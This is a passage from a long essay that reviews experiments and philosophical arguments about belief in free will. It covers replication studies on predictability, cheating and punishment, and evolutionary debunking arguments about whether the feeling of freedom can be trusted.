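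The experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees feel free. The researchers measured how the chimpanzees responded to competitors, not how they experienced their own choices, and an animal could recognise that a rival has goals without feeling that its own options are open. The closest evidence about animals' own actions is the earlier finding that apes learn causes by intervening, which doesn't show that they feel free either.

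### Self and others

In 2010, the psychologists Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler reported that people think they have more free will than other people have. In one experiment, American students rated their own decisions and life events as less predictable than a roommate's. Pronin and Kugler treated unpredictability as a sign of free will, reasoning that we see other people as acting out fixed personalities and ourselves as responding freely to each situation.

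Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024), in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, repeated this experiment three times. Participants rated six events, such as choice of university, future career and choice of spouse, from 1 ("not at all predictable") to 7 ("extremely predictable"). In the largest study, some participants rated only their own life or only someone else's, and others rated both.

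| Participants | Number | Own life | Other's life | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Hong Kong | 47 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 0.84 |
| American students online | 126 | 4.25 | 4.57 | 0.30 |
| Larger online study, each rating one life | 424 | 3.27 | 3.58 | 0.33 |
| Larger online study, each rating both lives | 434 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

The gap between ratings of the two lives was 1.08 standard deviations in the original study. Over the three replications, it averaged 0.36 when different people rated each life, but disappeared when the same people rated both. It was clearer for future events than for past ones. The effect is probably real but much smaller than it first seemed.

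Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that people who rate only themselves overlook something that they correct for when they compare themselves with others. If the gap came from a wish to see themselves favourably, it should have remained after the comparison. Their explanation is plausible, but people may also have given matching answers to seem consistent.

The small gap in the replications doesn't refute Voland's view that people see freedom in others first, because his claim is about how the idea begins. We might still expect adults to find others at least as unpredictable as themselves, and the replications found nothing like the reverse of the original effect. But by adulthood, people have had years to find patterns in their friends' behaviour, and on his view they never needed a theory to predict their own. The children's answers remain better evidence for him because children are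 closer to the age when the idea would be forming.

The results fit Glymour's account reasonably well, since he thinks people see freedom in others almost as readily as in themselves. Wilson's account requires people to be confident in their own freedom but not to think they are freer than others, so it is compatible with people seeing themselves and others as equally free.

However, the ratings may have little to do with freedom. Chandrashekar and colleagues say it is unclear whether people connect being unpredictable with having free will, and the questionnaire that Duan and colleagues studied measures belief in unpredictability separately from belief in free will. Whom you marry depends partly on whom you meet and whether they say yes. Someone could find their own future hard to predict because so much of it is outside their control, which is nearly the opposite of feeling free.

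### Loss of control

The control explanation makes its most distinctive prediction about people who lose control, and experiments on acting under orders partly test it. In 2016, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues had pairs of volunteers take turns pressing one of two keys. One key earned the person pressing it a little money at the other volunteer's expense, in some cases by giving them a mild electric shock. Sometimes the volunteers chose which key to press, and sometimes an experimenter told them. A tone followed each press, and the volunteers estimated the delay.

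The delay between acting and hearing the tone seemed longer to volunteers under orders than when they chose for themselves, so there was less intentional binding. Caspar and colleagues concluded that orders weaken the sense of agency. But even if binding is a good measure of agency, a weaker sense of having caused the tone isn't the same as feeling that there was no other option, and the volunteers could have refused.

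If the result extends to the feeling of freedom, the control explanation predicts it, because the experimenter had taken over part of the choice. The accountability explanation predicts it too, because people who obey orders expect less blame. The two make different predictions about harmless orders, where someone else is still choosing but there is no blame to avoid. The learning explanation has more trouble accounting for the result, because a key chosen by someone else produced the tone just as reliably, so people could learn as much from pressing it. Glymour could say that people stop assuming their actions are free as soon as they can see what is causing them, though the theory gives no reason why they should do so when the cause is harmless.

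The pandemic restricted people's choices on a much larger scale. In late 2020, Seto (2024, *At freedom's edge*) asked 204 American adults to describe their lives before the pandemic, during emergency quarantine and after their state began to reopen. After each description, they rated seven statements, such as "People have complete free will", from 1 to 7. In a second study in 2022, Seto asked another 220 people the same questions and added a period two years into the pandemic.

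| Study | Before | Quarantine | Reopening | Two years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.95 | 4.86 | 5.00 | – |
| 2022 | 5.05 | 4.94 | 5.12 | 5.15 |

Ratings of belief in free will were lowest for the quarantine period in both studies. Seto concludes that belief fell during quarantine and then recovered, but the drop was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Participants gave all their ratings in one sitting, from memory, so nobody measured what they believed during quarantine. They had just described being stuck at home, and may have guessed that a lower rating was the sensible answer.

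Even if the drop is real, it is hard to say which explanation it favours. Wilson would expect confidence in free will to hold up well in a crisis, and it did. But the statements are general opinions about people, and quarantine gives no obvious reason to change them. The control explanation doesn't clearly predict a large fall either. Quarantine removed options but not self-control, and staying at home when you want to go out may take more self-control than usual.

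If feeling free is a by-product of planning, someone in quarantine should no longer feel able to go to the cinema, because going has dropped off the list of options, but should feel as free as ever about which film to watch at home. If the feeling is instead a gauge of self-control, it should fall for both choices when the person is tired or drunk, even if both options are still available. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people about particular choices while they were making them, and vary the number of options separately from the person's self-control.

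## What the explanations predict about the effects of believing in free will

Psychologists can't take away people's feeling of freedom to see how they behave without it, but they can try to change what people believe about free will. Two of the five explanations make fairly clear predictions about the effects. Wilson thinks confidence in free will protects people from fatalism, so people who lose some of that confidence should try less hard. Clark and colleagues think belief in free will supports punishment, so people who lose some of that belief should be less willing to punish. Their account also predicts that wanting to punish someone strengthens the belief. If the belief is only a by-product of planning, there is no particular reason to expect any of these effects.

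The explanations are about what helped our ancestors reproduce, but they also make predictions about people today. A taste for sweet things still makes people eat sugar, even where sugar no longer does them any good. Similarly, if belief in free will spread because it made people try harder, it should still make them try harder, whether or not this now leads to more children. Failing to find this effect would count against the explanation more strongly than finding it would support the explanation, since a belief can have useful effects that had nothing to do with why it spread.

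The belief a questionnaire measures may also differ from whatever natural selection favoured. If the feeling of freedom kept our ancestors motivated, an experiment that changes only people's opinions hardly tests the evolutionary explanation.

### Effort and honesty

Most of this research goes back to two experiments on cheating in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008). In the first, 30 students read one of two passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. One argued that free will is an illusion, and the other didn't mention free will. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer and were told that, because of a fault, the answer to each problem would appear unless they pressed a key, so they could cheat by doing nothing.

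Those who had read the argument against free will cheated more. In the second experiment, students could overpay themselves for their performance on a test. Those who had read statements supporting determinism did, but those who had read statements supporting free will didn't. Vohs and Schooler concluded that believing in free will helps people behave well. Baumeister and colleagues soon reported that weakening the belief also made people more aggressive and less helpful.

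The effects in the first experiment were suspiciously large. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering the value of believing in free will*, calculate that the passage lowered belief in free will by 1.20 standard deviations and raised cheating by 0.88. If the change in belief caused the change in cheating, belief in free will would have to be one of the strongest influences on whether students cheat, which is hard to believe. The researchers then ran five studies with 2,499 people in total, using the original methods or very similar ones. They mostly failed to reproduce the results, and found it difficult even to change people's beliefs reliably.

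In *Many Labs 5*, Buttrick, Aczel and colleagues (2020) tested whether an earlier replication had failed because its arguments against free will were hard to understand and its questionnaire was unreliable. They compared the earlier materials with clearer arguments and a better questionnaire. The improvements made no difference. Across both versions, the arguments changed belief in free will and cheating by less than a tenth of a standard deviation each.

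*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table shows the average effects of arguments against free will, in standard deviations. A positive number means the arguments increased the outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | After correcting for bias |
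|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0.00 |

The correction adjusts for researchers being more likely to publish a small experiment if it finds a large effect. In these data, small experiments tended to find effects on behaviour and large ones to find none. The correction extends that trend to estimate what a very large experiment would find. When it reversed the direction of an effect, Genschow and colleagues recorded the effect as zero. They warn that the method is unreliable when there are few experiments, as there were on cheating, conformity and punishment.

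We might still expect effects on behaviour in the experiments that succeeded in changing people's beliefs. The average effect on cheating was 0.94 in those experiments and 0.02 in the others, but three of the four results behind the larger figure came from Vohs and Schooler's own paper. For antisocial behaviour in general, experiments that changed beliefs found no larger effects than the rest.

Genschow and colleagues conclude that reading an argument against free will changes people's opinions a little, but that there is insufficient evidence that it changes what they do. They add that some opinions may be too weak to affect behaviour. The average person who read such an argument scored lower on belief in free will than about 61% of the comparison group, and the difference was smaller when researchers measured it at the end of the experiment instead of immediately. *Manipulating free will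 beliefs using online video games* raises the concern that people who have just read an argument against free will may give the answers they think the researchers want, so some of the difference may not be a change of opinion.

The messages also change other beliefs. On one questionnaire, they lowered belief in dualism, the view that the mind is more than the brain, by 0.29 standard deviations and belief in free will by 0.25. So even a reliable effect on behaviour might not come from belief in free will. A follow-up to Baumeister's work on helping found that belief in dualism was the better predictor (*It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping*).

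Cheating is an awkward test of Wilson's explanation, because the students who overpaid themselves left with more money, and people can put effort into cheating. Experiments on self-control come closer to what Wilson had in mind. After pressing a wrong key, people usually respond more slowly on the next attempt, which psychologists treat as a sign that they are trying to control their performance. In 2013, Rigoni and colleagues reported that people slowed down less after reading Crick's argument against free will. Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, repeated the experiment online with a larger sample. The passage lowered belief in free will by between 0.20 and 0.33 standard deviations, but did not reduce how much people slowed down after errors. In the experiment that *Automatic or controlled* describes, changing people's belief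 in free will had no substantial effect on cognitive control either.

Outside the laboratory, people who believe more strongly in free will seem to take better care of themselves. St Quinton and Crescioni (2024), in *Free to be Healthy?*, asked 297 people with an average age of 22 about six health habits over the previous four weeks. Belief in free will correlated 0.63 with physical activity, 0.38 with eating fruit and vegetables, and −0.31 with drinking alcohol. In a second study, 249 people reported their habits four weeks after answering the questionnaire on free will, and the correlations were similar.

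These correlations are remarkably strong, but they don't show that the belief makes people exercise. Someone who goes running every week has good reason to think people can do what they decide to do, while someone who has tried and failed to stop drinking may come to doubt it. Asking about habits four weeks later doesn't settle which causes which, because most habits last longer than that. People also rated their own habits, answering one question about each.

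Another result from the same studies is more damaging to Wilson's explanation. St Quinton and Crescioni also asked people how far they agreed with determinism, and in the first two studies their answers didn't correlate significantly with any of the six habits. If people needed protection from the thought of determinism, those who accept it should make less effort, but the studies found no sign of that.

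So the evidence gives little support to the idea that people need to believe in free will to stay motivated, and it is much less relevant to whether they need to feel free. *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* describes an experiment in which encouraging people to believe in determinism weakened an indirect measure of their sense of agency but did not change their own reports of being in control. As long as arguments have so little effect on how acting feels, Wilson can say that the experiments did not change the source of people's motivation. The experiments then don't refute his explanation, but it is left with no experimental support.

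### Does wanting to punish strengthen the belief?

The worse a crime is, the more readily people see it as freely chosen and deserving of severe punishment, according to the psychologist Peter Ditto in Yale Daily News. He gives the example of prosecutors deciding whether to try a teenager as an adult, when they should presumably consider how well the teenager could understand and control what they did.

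*Free to punish* (Clark, Luguri, Ditto and colleagues, 2014) reports five studies of whether the desire to punish strengthens belief in free will. People expressed a stronger belief in free will after considering an immoral action than after considering a neutral one, and a second study suggested that the desire to punish explained the difference. In a third, students who learned of what seemed to be a real case of cheating in their class also believed more strongly in free will. In a fourth, people who had read about immoral behaviour saw less merit in research against free will. The fifth found that belief in free will was stronger in countries with more crime, but this is the weakest result, since countries with different crime rates differ in many other ways.

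The results concern both a general belief about people, such as "People have free will", and a judgement about a particular person, such as "He robbed the shop of his own free will". It would be much more surprising for a robbery to change the general belief, because one robbery is almost no evidence about whether humans have free will.

Monroe and Ysidron (2019) tried to replicate the findings in three experiments. Hearing about immoral behaviour did not increase people's general belief in free will, but people did attribute more free will to someone who behaved immorally than to someone who did something neutral. Monroe and Ysidron think that people infer free will from any action that departs from what others expect, whether it is good, bad or merely strange, and that wanting to blame someone has nothing to do with it. For example, someone who wears a swimming costume to a funeral seems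 to have chosen it more freely than someone who wears black, who may just be doing what everyone does. A fourth experiment supported their account.

Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019) replied in *Motivated free will belief* with 14 new studies, involving 4,014 people in total. In eight of them, participants rated the behaviour meant to provoke a desire to punish as no more abnormal than the comparison behaviour, but it still led to stronger judgements of free will. So abnormality can't be the whole explanation.

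They also combined the existing studies and found that bad behaviour had an average effect of r = 0.25 on how much free will people attributed to the person who behaved badly, and r = 0.13 on people's general belief in free will. On this scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the behaviour people read about completely determines their answers. An effect of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's beliefs.

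The effect on general belief depended on the questionnaire. It averaged 0.04 in studies that, like Monroe and Ysidron's, mixed the statements about free will with statements on other subjects. Shorter questionnaires that people answered immediately produced effects between 0.09 and 0.28. Clark, Winegard and Shariff think this explains why the replications failed, and it may. But because scores barely rose when the statements were mixed with others, people's belief in free will probably did not change much. The higher scores on the short questionnaires seem closer to a passing expression of anger.

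The average effect on attributions also depended on the comparison group. It was 0.30 when that group read about something neutral and 0.05 when they also read about something bad. The motivational account can explain this, because if a stronger desire to punish makes people see more freedom, two bad actions should produce a smaller difference than a bad action and a neutral one. But a robbery also differs from a neutral action in other ways. For example, it usually takes a more deliberate decision, and people may be responding to that.

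Studies of good behaviour suggest that both sides are partly right. The Science Trends article describes research in which people attributed the most free will to bad actions, less to good ones and the least to neutral ones. They saw more freedom in good actions that were unusual or took willpower, as Monroe and Ysidron would expect. Unusualness didn't have this effect for bad actions, but people who felt more outrage and a greater desire to punish saw more freedom in them. It is unclear whether the outrage or the judgement of freedom came first, because thinking that someone acted freely is a good reason to be angrier with them.

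In *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), the published version of their reply, Clark and colleagues accept that the evidence is "not dispositive", which seems right. Both sides have found that people see more freedom in wrongdoers. It is less clear how much of this is due to a desire to punish, and the effect on people's general belief in free will is small at best.

### Does the belief make people punish?

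In *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026) gave 8,917 people ten short cases of wrongdoing. In one, a car park clerk gives someone too much change and they keep it. In another, a driver dents a parked car and leaves without a note. Participants rated how much the person in each case deserved punishment, from 1 to 7, and how much they themselves agreed with five statements about free will.

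People who believed more strongly in free will were more punitive, but the difference was small. Within a country, someone whose belief was one standard deviation stronger gave ratings about 0.11 points higher, where the average rating was 4.33. The importance of religion in people's lives had a larger association, at 0.18 points. Countries with stronger average belief were also more punitive (0.24 points), but Walton and colleagues caution that the questionnaires may not allow fair comparisons of averages between countries. They found no significant link between a country's average belief and its support for the death penalty, though they had data for only 38 countries.

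The survey is the best evidence that the association is widespread. Earlier work mostly covered North Americans and serious crimes, and a small difference among nearly 9,000 people is unlikely to be chance. But the survey doesn't show why belief in free will and punitiveness go together. Belief in free will might make people more punitive, or punitive people might adopt the belief because it justifies them, as Clark and colleagues think. Something else might produce both. Walton and colleagues controlled for age, gender, religion and politics, but not for other possible causes such as having strict parents. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any questionnaire, which would raise their scores on both measures.

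Some experiments seem to settle the direction of causation. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free will and punishment*, found that people became less retributive after learning about the brain processes behind behaviour from a short text or a university neuroscience course. Retribution means making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it. Support for punishment that deters crime or protects the public doesn't necessarily fall in such experiments.

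Other studies found no effect. In *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) weakened people's general belief in free will without changing how much they blamed or punished others. Genschow and colleagues mention a study in which reading a text against free will weakened professional judges' belief in it but did not change their judgements.

These failures are only weak evidence against an effect. Suppose the association in the 44-country survey exists entirely because belief in free will increases support for punishment. Ratings of punishment had a standard deviation of 1.12, so a difference of 0.11 points is about 0.10 standard deviations. The messages in the meta-analysis lowered belief by 0.29 standard deviations, so they should reduce punishment by about 0.29 × 0.10, or 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 20,000 people in each group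 to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, but the experiments in the meta-analysis averaged fewer than 100.

The same calculation casts doubt on the successful experiments. The published ones lowered punishment by 0.23 standard deviations on average, about eight times the reduction expected from the survey. Either chance and selective publication exaggerated the effect, or the messages worked in some other way. A text about neurons might, for instance, lead people to see an offender as a patient, whatever they think about free will.

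The accountability explanation therefore has some support, though mostly for the claim that people see more freedom where they want to blame. It remains uncertain whether people punish because they believe in free will, and any such effect is probably small. A small effect could still matter over thousands of generations, but researchers would have to show that it benefited the believers themselves, which none of these studies tried to do.

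Clark, Winegard and Shariff suspect that people have come to rely more on belief in free will to justify punishment as societies have become more humane and more concerned with whether offenders deserve what they get. If so, our ancestors needed that justification less than we do, which makes the evolutionary version harder to defend. Natural selection may have favoured anger at wrongdoers, but the habit of defending that anger by calling wrongdoers free may owe more to recent culture.

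## Whether an evolutionary explanation discredits the feeling

Researchers haven't established any of the five evolutionary explanations. If one of them were correct, it might seem to show that people feel free only because the feeling helped their ancestors, or came with something that did, and that the feeling is therefore no guide to whether they are free.

In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) compares this kind of reasoning to learning that a book you took for a factual account of events on a distant planet is a novel by someone who knew nothing about distant planets. You should stop believing the book, although the author might have got everything right by luck. But explaining a belief doesn't always discredit it. If you think it's raining because you can see drops on the window, learning how your eyes work gives you no reason to change your mind, since you wouldn't have seen the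 drops if it had been dry.

The debunking argument can be set out as follows:

1. People believe something because of a certain process.
2. The process would have led them to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. People who know this, and have no other evidence for the belief, aren't justified in holding it.
4. So people who know this, and have no other evidence for the belief, aren't justified in holding it about the matter in question.

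As Korman notes, a debunker can accept that people were justified in holding the belief until they learned where it came from. A feeling can't be justified or unjustified, but a similar debunking argument can show that it doesn't support a belief, just as you can't learn the temperature from a thermometer stuck at 20°C, even if it happens to be right.

### Two beliefs about choosing

Take the belief that our choices are undetermined. Imagine two groups of early humans. In one group, the state of a person's brain always determines what they choose. In the other, it leaves a small chance that they will choose differently. People in both groups plan, learn and control themselves equally well.

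On all five explanations, we would expect both groups to feel equally free. They could learn equally well from shaking trees, since an action can have a cause and still be unconfounded. They would find each other about equally hard to predict, because nobody in either group can see what produces other people's behaviour. Blame would influence both groups, and confidence would encourage both. If the feeling is a gauge of self-control, or just what planning is like, it would also be the same in both groups. So the second premise holds for this belief whichever explanation is right, which helps the debunker because nobody knows which one is.

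If the feeling is equally likely either way, it can't be evidence that choices are undetermined. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that choices are undetermined, and that 95% of people would feel free in either case. The probability that choices are undetermined, given that someone feels free, is then

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.3,

which is what you started with. This also shows what is wrong with Capes's comparison to a zebra. An animal's looking like a zebra is good evidence that it is one, because most other animals would look different. A determined choice wouldn't feel any different.

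We also believe that deliberating affects what we do. If it had no effect, like the sums in the first section's program that always printed "bus", people who skipped it would do better because they would save time and energy. We would then expect the ability to disappear or never to evolve. Natural selection could favour deliberation only if it usually changed what people did. People can also notice when their decisions have no effect. If you decide to stand up and your legs don't move, you quickly stop believing that you can stand up by deciding to.

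So the second premise is false, or at least much less plausible, for this belief. People sometimes misjudge particular actions, as did the students who thought they had intended the confederate's stops, but these mistakes don't suggest that people would believe their deliberation was effective even if it never was.

The belief would be even better supported if the process that controls our actions also produced the feeling of controlling them. A barometer reading is good evidence of a coming storm, although the storm doesn't cause it, because falling air pressure causes both. Korman describes a similar reply to debunkers, in which a third factor explains both the belief and the fact.

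If Wilson is right that confidence protects people from fatalism, they may overestimate how much their efforts matter, so an evolutionary explanation could discredit the strength of the belief. If Voland is right that mental states have no effects, the belief is false, but that follows from epiphenomenalism, which Voland assumes, and not from the evolutionary explanation.

A feeling can therefore be a good guide to one thing and a poor guide to another. Korman gives the example of a space that looks empty but is full of air. The experience is inaccurate, but it reliably distinguishes spaces you can walk through from spaces you can't. Similarly, feeling that you could cycle to work but couldn't take the tram may be a reliable guide to what would happen if you tried, even if it wrongly presents your choice as undetermined. If the feeling represents only this practical kind of control, as compatibilists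 such as Horgan think, the debunking argument gives us little reason to distrust it.

### Ignorance of causes

The first premise requires an account of the process that makes choices seem undetermined. Spinoza's *Ethics* offers an old one, in which people think they are free because they are aware of their actions but not of what causes them. A baby thinks it freely wants milk, and a drunk thinks he freely says things he would have kept to himself when sober.

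But failing to notice any causes is a reason to conclude that there are none only if you would expect to notice them. If you look around your kitchen and don't see an elephant, you can be sure there isn't one, but you can't rule out fleas in the same way. According to May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Bound*, Nichols argues in the 2015 book that people draw this conclusion because they wrongly assume they could tell if their decisions were determined. If Nichols is right, the belief in undetermined choice is unjustified because it rests on an assumption that we have good reason to reject.

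In *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*, Kissel (2022) objects that this kind of explanation would also imply beliefs that people don't form. Suppose someone throws a ball, it lands in a potted plant, and the lights immediately go out. You don't see what made the lights go out, but you don't conclude that nothing did. A defender of Spinoza could reply that people already assume that lights go out for a reason. Kissel answers that the defender must then explain why people don't assume the same about choices, and that it would be circular to say they already think choices are undetermined.

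Research that Simkulet mentions in a review of *Bound* suggests that young children expect objects, but not people, to behave deterministically. This would explain why people draw different conclusions about lights and choices, but it wouldn't explain why children make the distinction. Byrnes's account of how the brain learns to see some things as spontaneous might help explain that.

Nichols has another explanation for why people overrate their access to the causes of their choices. Most people think they understand how a lock or a bicycle works until they try to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and people may have it about their decisions too. If so, they think they have found everything relevant to a decision, and since they can't find anything that made it inevitable, they conclude that nothing did.

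Kissel replies that people have this illusion about locks too, but don't think that locks are undetermined. A stronger illusion about choices would explain the difference, but there is no good evidence for one. Kissel also points out that people have the illusion about things they believe to be deterministic mechanisms. If they have it about choices for the same reason, they must believe that choices are determined to end up believing that choices aren't.

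The point about locks is a serious problem for Nichols. The last objection is weaker, because you can overestimate how well you understand something without thinking of it as a mechanism. For example, people sometimes wrongly think they know exactly why a friend got divorced, without thinking of the friend as a machine.

### Imagined options

Deery traces the belief to the way people imagine the future. Deery and Nahmias call simulating possible futures to decide what to do "prospection". Much of this simulation is unconscious. You become aware of it mainly when the options involve values that are hard to compare, as when a colleague phones on your day off and you have promised to play football with your children. You then compare the options partly by how each imagined future makes you feel.

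Deery thinks that because your causal model leaves out the causes of your choice, the options seem more open than ignorance alone would make them. If a plate falls without breaking, "it could have broken" may mean only that nobody knew beforehand that it wouldn't. Possibility in this sense is compatible with determinism. But you may know that you always answer when a certain colleague calls, and set that knowledge aside to imagine declining. Declining then seems possible in a richer sense than "for all I know, I will decline", and you can easily mistake this openness for an absence of causes.

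Nichols thinks people draw a bad conclusion from an experience that doesn't itself suggest indeterminism, whereas Deery thinks the experience itself does, because of how the brain produces it. Deery's account avoids the problem of the ball and the lights, since you weren't deciding whether the lights should go out.

But Deery's account faces a similar problem. An engineer who works out what would happen if a valve were open or closed also ignores whatever sets the valve's position, but doesn't conclude that nothing sets it. Deery would need to explain why we make this mistake about our own choices. Perhaps it is because the engineer can easily switch to a model that includes the valve's causes, while someone trying to decide can't make the decision by predicting it.

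### How people think about reasons

Kissel suggests looking instead at how people experience their reasons. Suppose you want to eat something wholesome and have three dishes to choose from. One is full of protein, one has unusual vitamins, and one is a good source of energy. You have a reason to choose each, but none of your reasons requires you to choose that dish over the others. Perhaps people conclude from this that nothing causes their choice either.

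Kissel considers two versions of this idea and finds serious faults in both. In the first, people think of reasons as justifying choices, so they don't see choices as the kind of thing that has causes, just as it would be odd to ask whether 1 + 1 causes 2. But people also have reasons for their beliefs, and they don't generally think their beliefs are undetermined. There is also evidence that people ordinarily think reasons cause actions.

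The second version starts from that evidence. People feel that their reasons don't necessitate their choice, and they think of reasons as causes, so they conclude that causes don't necessitate it. This inference seems to require them to believe that reasons are the only causes of a choice, which is obviously false. Kissel suggests that people might consider only reasons while they are deliberating. If so, we would expect people to see a choice as more determined when they don't think it came from deliberation, for example when they think someone took a drink because of alcoholism.

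But the second version still depends on a confusion between two meanings of "necessitate". A reason necessitates a choice if it would be irrational to choose anything else, whereas a cause necessitates a choice if nothing else can happen. The confusion should also work in the other direction, and people who think a cause made a choice inevitable should also think the chooser had overwhelming reasons for it. They don't think this about someone acting under hypnosis, for example.

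Kissel's best suggestion is a more modest one, that people treat the influence of their reasons as a clue to the influence of causes. Someone who knows they should go to bed and stays up anyway feels the pull of a reason and sees that it didn't settle what they did. They might take this as a sign that nothing else settled it either.

Kissel leaves this version for future work, but some existing evidence seems to count against it. In the 2013 study of charities, most people strongly preferred to help children with cancer, so they presumably felt more pressure from their reasons than people choosing between two similar tree charities. Yet on average both groups agreed almost equally that determinism would have prevented them from choosing differently. Kissel could answer that reasons hardly ever completely necessitate a choice, so both groups noticed the same gap. But Kissel also suggests that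 choices should seem less free when reasons weigh more heavily on one side, and the ratings show little sign of that. Kissel acknowledges that the explanation also doesn't cover the feeling that a choice is up to us.

None of these explanations is fully convincing, so libertarians can deny the first premise and say that people believe their choices are undetermined because they perceive this. But a process like the ones Spinoza, Deery and Kissel describe could produce the belief without such a perception. People plainly do overlook causes, imagine options and weigh reasons, although it is still unclear how these produce the belief. Without evidence that people can detect an absence of causes, the explanation that doesn't require this ability is simpler and therefore preferable.

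### Belief in determinism

Nichols thinks people also have a strong tendency to assume that everything has a cause, and that the problem of free will arises because this assumption conflicts with how their own choices seem to them. Simkulet objects that Nichols rejects the belief in undetermined choice as unjustified but leaves the belief in determinism equally unjustified.

This is right about the tendency to expect causes. An animal that looked for a hidden cause whenever something surprised it would often find food or avoid danger, even if a few events had no cause. So natural selection could have made people expect causes everywhere whether or not determinism was true.

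But people have other evidence about causes. Doctors, for example, have found the causes of many diseases that once seemed to strike at random, and would have found far fewer if nature were disorderly. This supports the view that choices have causes too. It doesn't show that those causes allow only one outcome, and quantum mechanics may give some reason to doubt that causes always do.

The debunking argument doesn't support determinism, but deflationary accounts don't depend on it. A choice can come from ordinary deliberation even if that deliberation involves some chance.

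### Unjustified beliefs can be true

Judging a belief only by where it came from is often a mistake, called the genetic fallacy. Jong and Visala's *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* examines whether evolutionary arguments against religious belief have to commit this fallacy. The version of the argument above avoids it, as long as the conclusion is only that the belief lacks support. If you believe a bridge is closed only because you dreamed it, you have no good reason for your belief, but the bridge might still be closed.

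So even a successful debunking argument wouldn't show that choices are determined, and it wouldn't affect libertarians who have other grounds for their view. But the Consequence Argument can't provide all the grounds they need, because it shows at most that free will requires undetermined choices, not that anyone makes them. Libertarians who had relied on the feeling as evidence that people do make such choices would need other evidence, perhaps about the brain.

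Korman points out that a debunking argument can also strengthen other arguments by removing a reason to resist the conclusion that something doesn't exist. Suppose neuroscientists one day found strong evidence that the brain works deterministically. Someone might reply that they know from experience that this can't be right. If the debunking argument is sound, that reply would give us no reason to doubt the evidence.

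### Perception and reasoning

Evolution also shaped our eyes and our ability to reason, so a debunking argument might seem to discredit those too. Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, whether or not it gives them true beliefs. *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* (Boucher, 2020) discusses whether this threatens our everyday beliefs. If it threatened reasoning as well, debunkers would not be justified in trusting their own argument.

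Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, raises a similar problem about morality. Some philosophers use evolution to discredit particular moral beliefs, but Kahane argues that this is incompatible with using it to discredit evaluative beliefs in general. Similarly, someone who uses evolution to discredit the belief in undetermined choice needs to explain why it doesn't discredit every other belief.

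The argument depends on the second premise as well as on the belief having evolved. A creature whose leopard sightings didn't depend on whether leopards were there would waste time running away, or fail to run when it should. Seeing leopards could help it survive only if its sightings were fairly accurate. The same is true of the belief that deliberation affects action, but not of the belief that choices are undetermined.

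*The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues that debunkers of morality rely on a claim that is true on one reading but supports their conclusion only on another, false reading. "Evolution explains why people feel free" is also ambiguous. It could mean that evolution gave people brains that feel free, which doesn't discredit the feeling, since evolution also gave them brains that see leopards. Or it could mean that people would feel free whatever the truth about their choices. This is probably true of the belief that choices are undetermined but false of the belief that people control them, so debunkers need to say which belief they mean.

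This reply doesn't refute every kind of scepticism. We rely on perception and reasoning to work out that leopards existed and that accurate vision helped our ancestors, so we can't use those facts as independent proof that perception and reasoning are reliable. But that is an old problem for all knowledge, and it gives us no special reason to trust the feeling that our choices are undetermined.

A more specific worry is that natural selection probably never tested our ability to judge abstract principles, such as the one behind the Consequence Argument. But debunkers rely on abstract principles too, and both they and their opponents can check these principles against clear cases, as in the example of the novel.

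### Does natural selection favour true beliefs?

A defender of the feeling might argue that evolution gives us reason to trust it. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) presume that true beliefs, unlike false ones, usually help creatures survive. They look for exceptions, meaning false beliefs that are useful in themselves rather than breakdowns or side effects.

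They find few, partly because people and brains learn to correct regular errors. If your alarm clock set itself ten minutes fast every night to give you extra time, you would subtract the ten minutes and stay in bed once you worked this out. The brain makes similar corrections. People who wear glasses that turn the world upside down are badly confused at first but adjust within days.

Another reason is that creatures can often get the benefit of a false belief without holding it. Because eating poison is worse than passing up safe food, an animal might benefit from believing that too many foods are poisonous, but it could get the same benefit by avoiding any food it wasn't sure about. Similarly, you look before crossing an empty road without believing that a car is coming.

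This is a problem for Wilson's explanation that people needed confidence in free will to avoid giving up, because a policy of continuing to try when in doubt would have had the same benefit. However, McKay and Dennett accept one exception, which psychologists call positive illusions. These are overly favourable beliefs about oneself, including an exaggerated sense of control, which would fit Wilson's idea quite well.

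Other researchers disagree about how rare useful false beliefs are. David Sloan Wilson and Lynn (2010) think successful belief systems depend heavily on such beliefs, but find the case for positive illusions weak. *It is likely misbelief never has a function* (2010) also questions whether positive illusions qualify, but from the opposite point of view. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett try to take a position between these two views.

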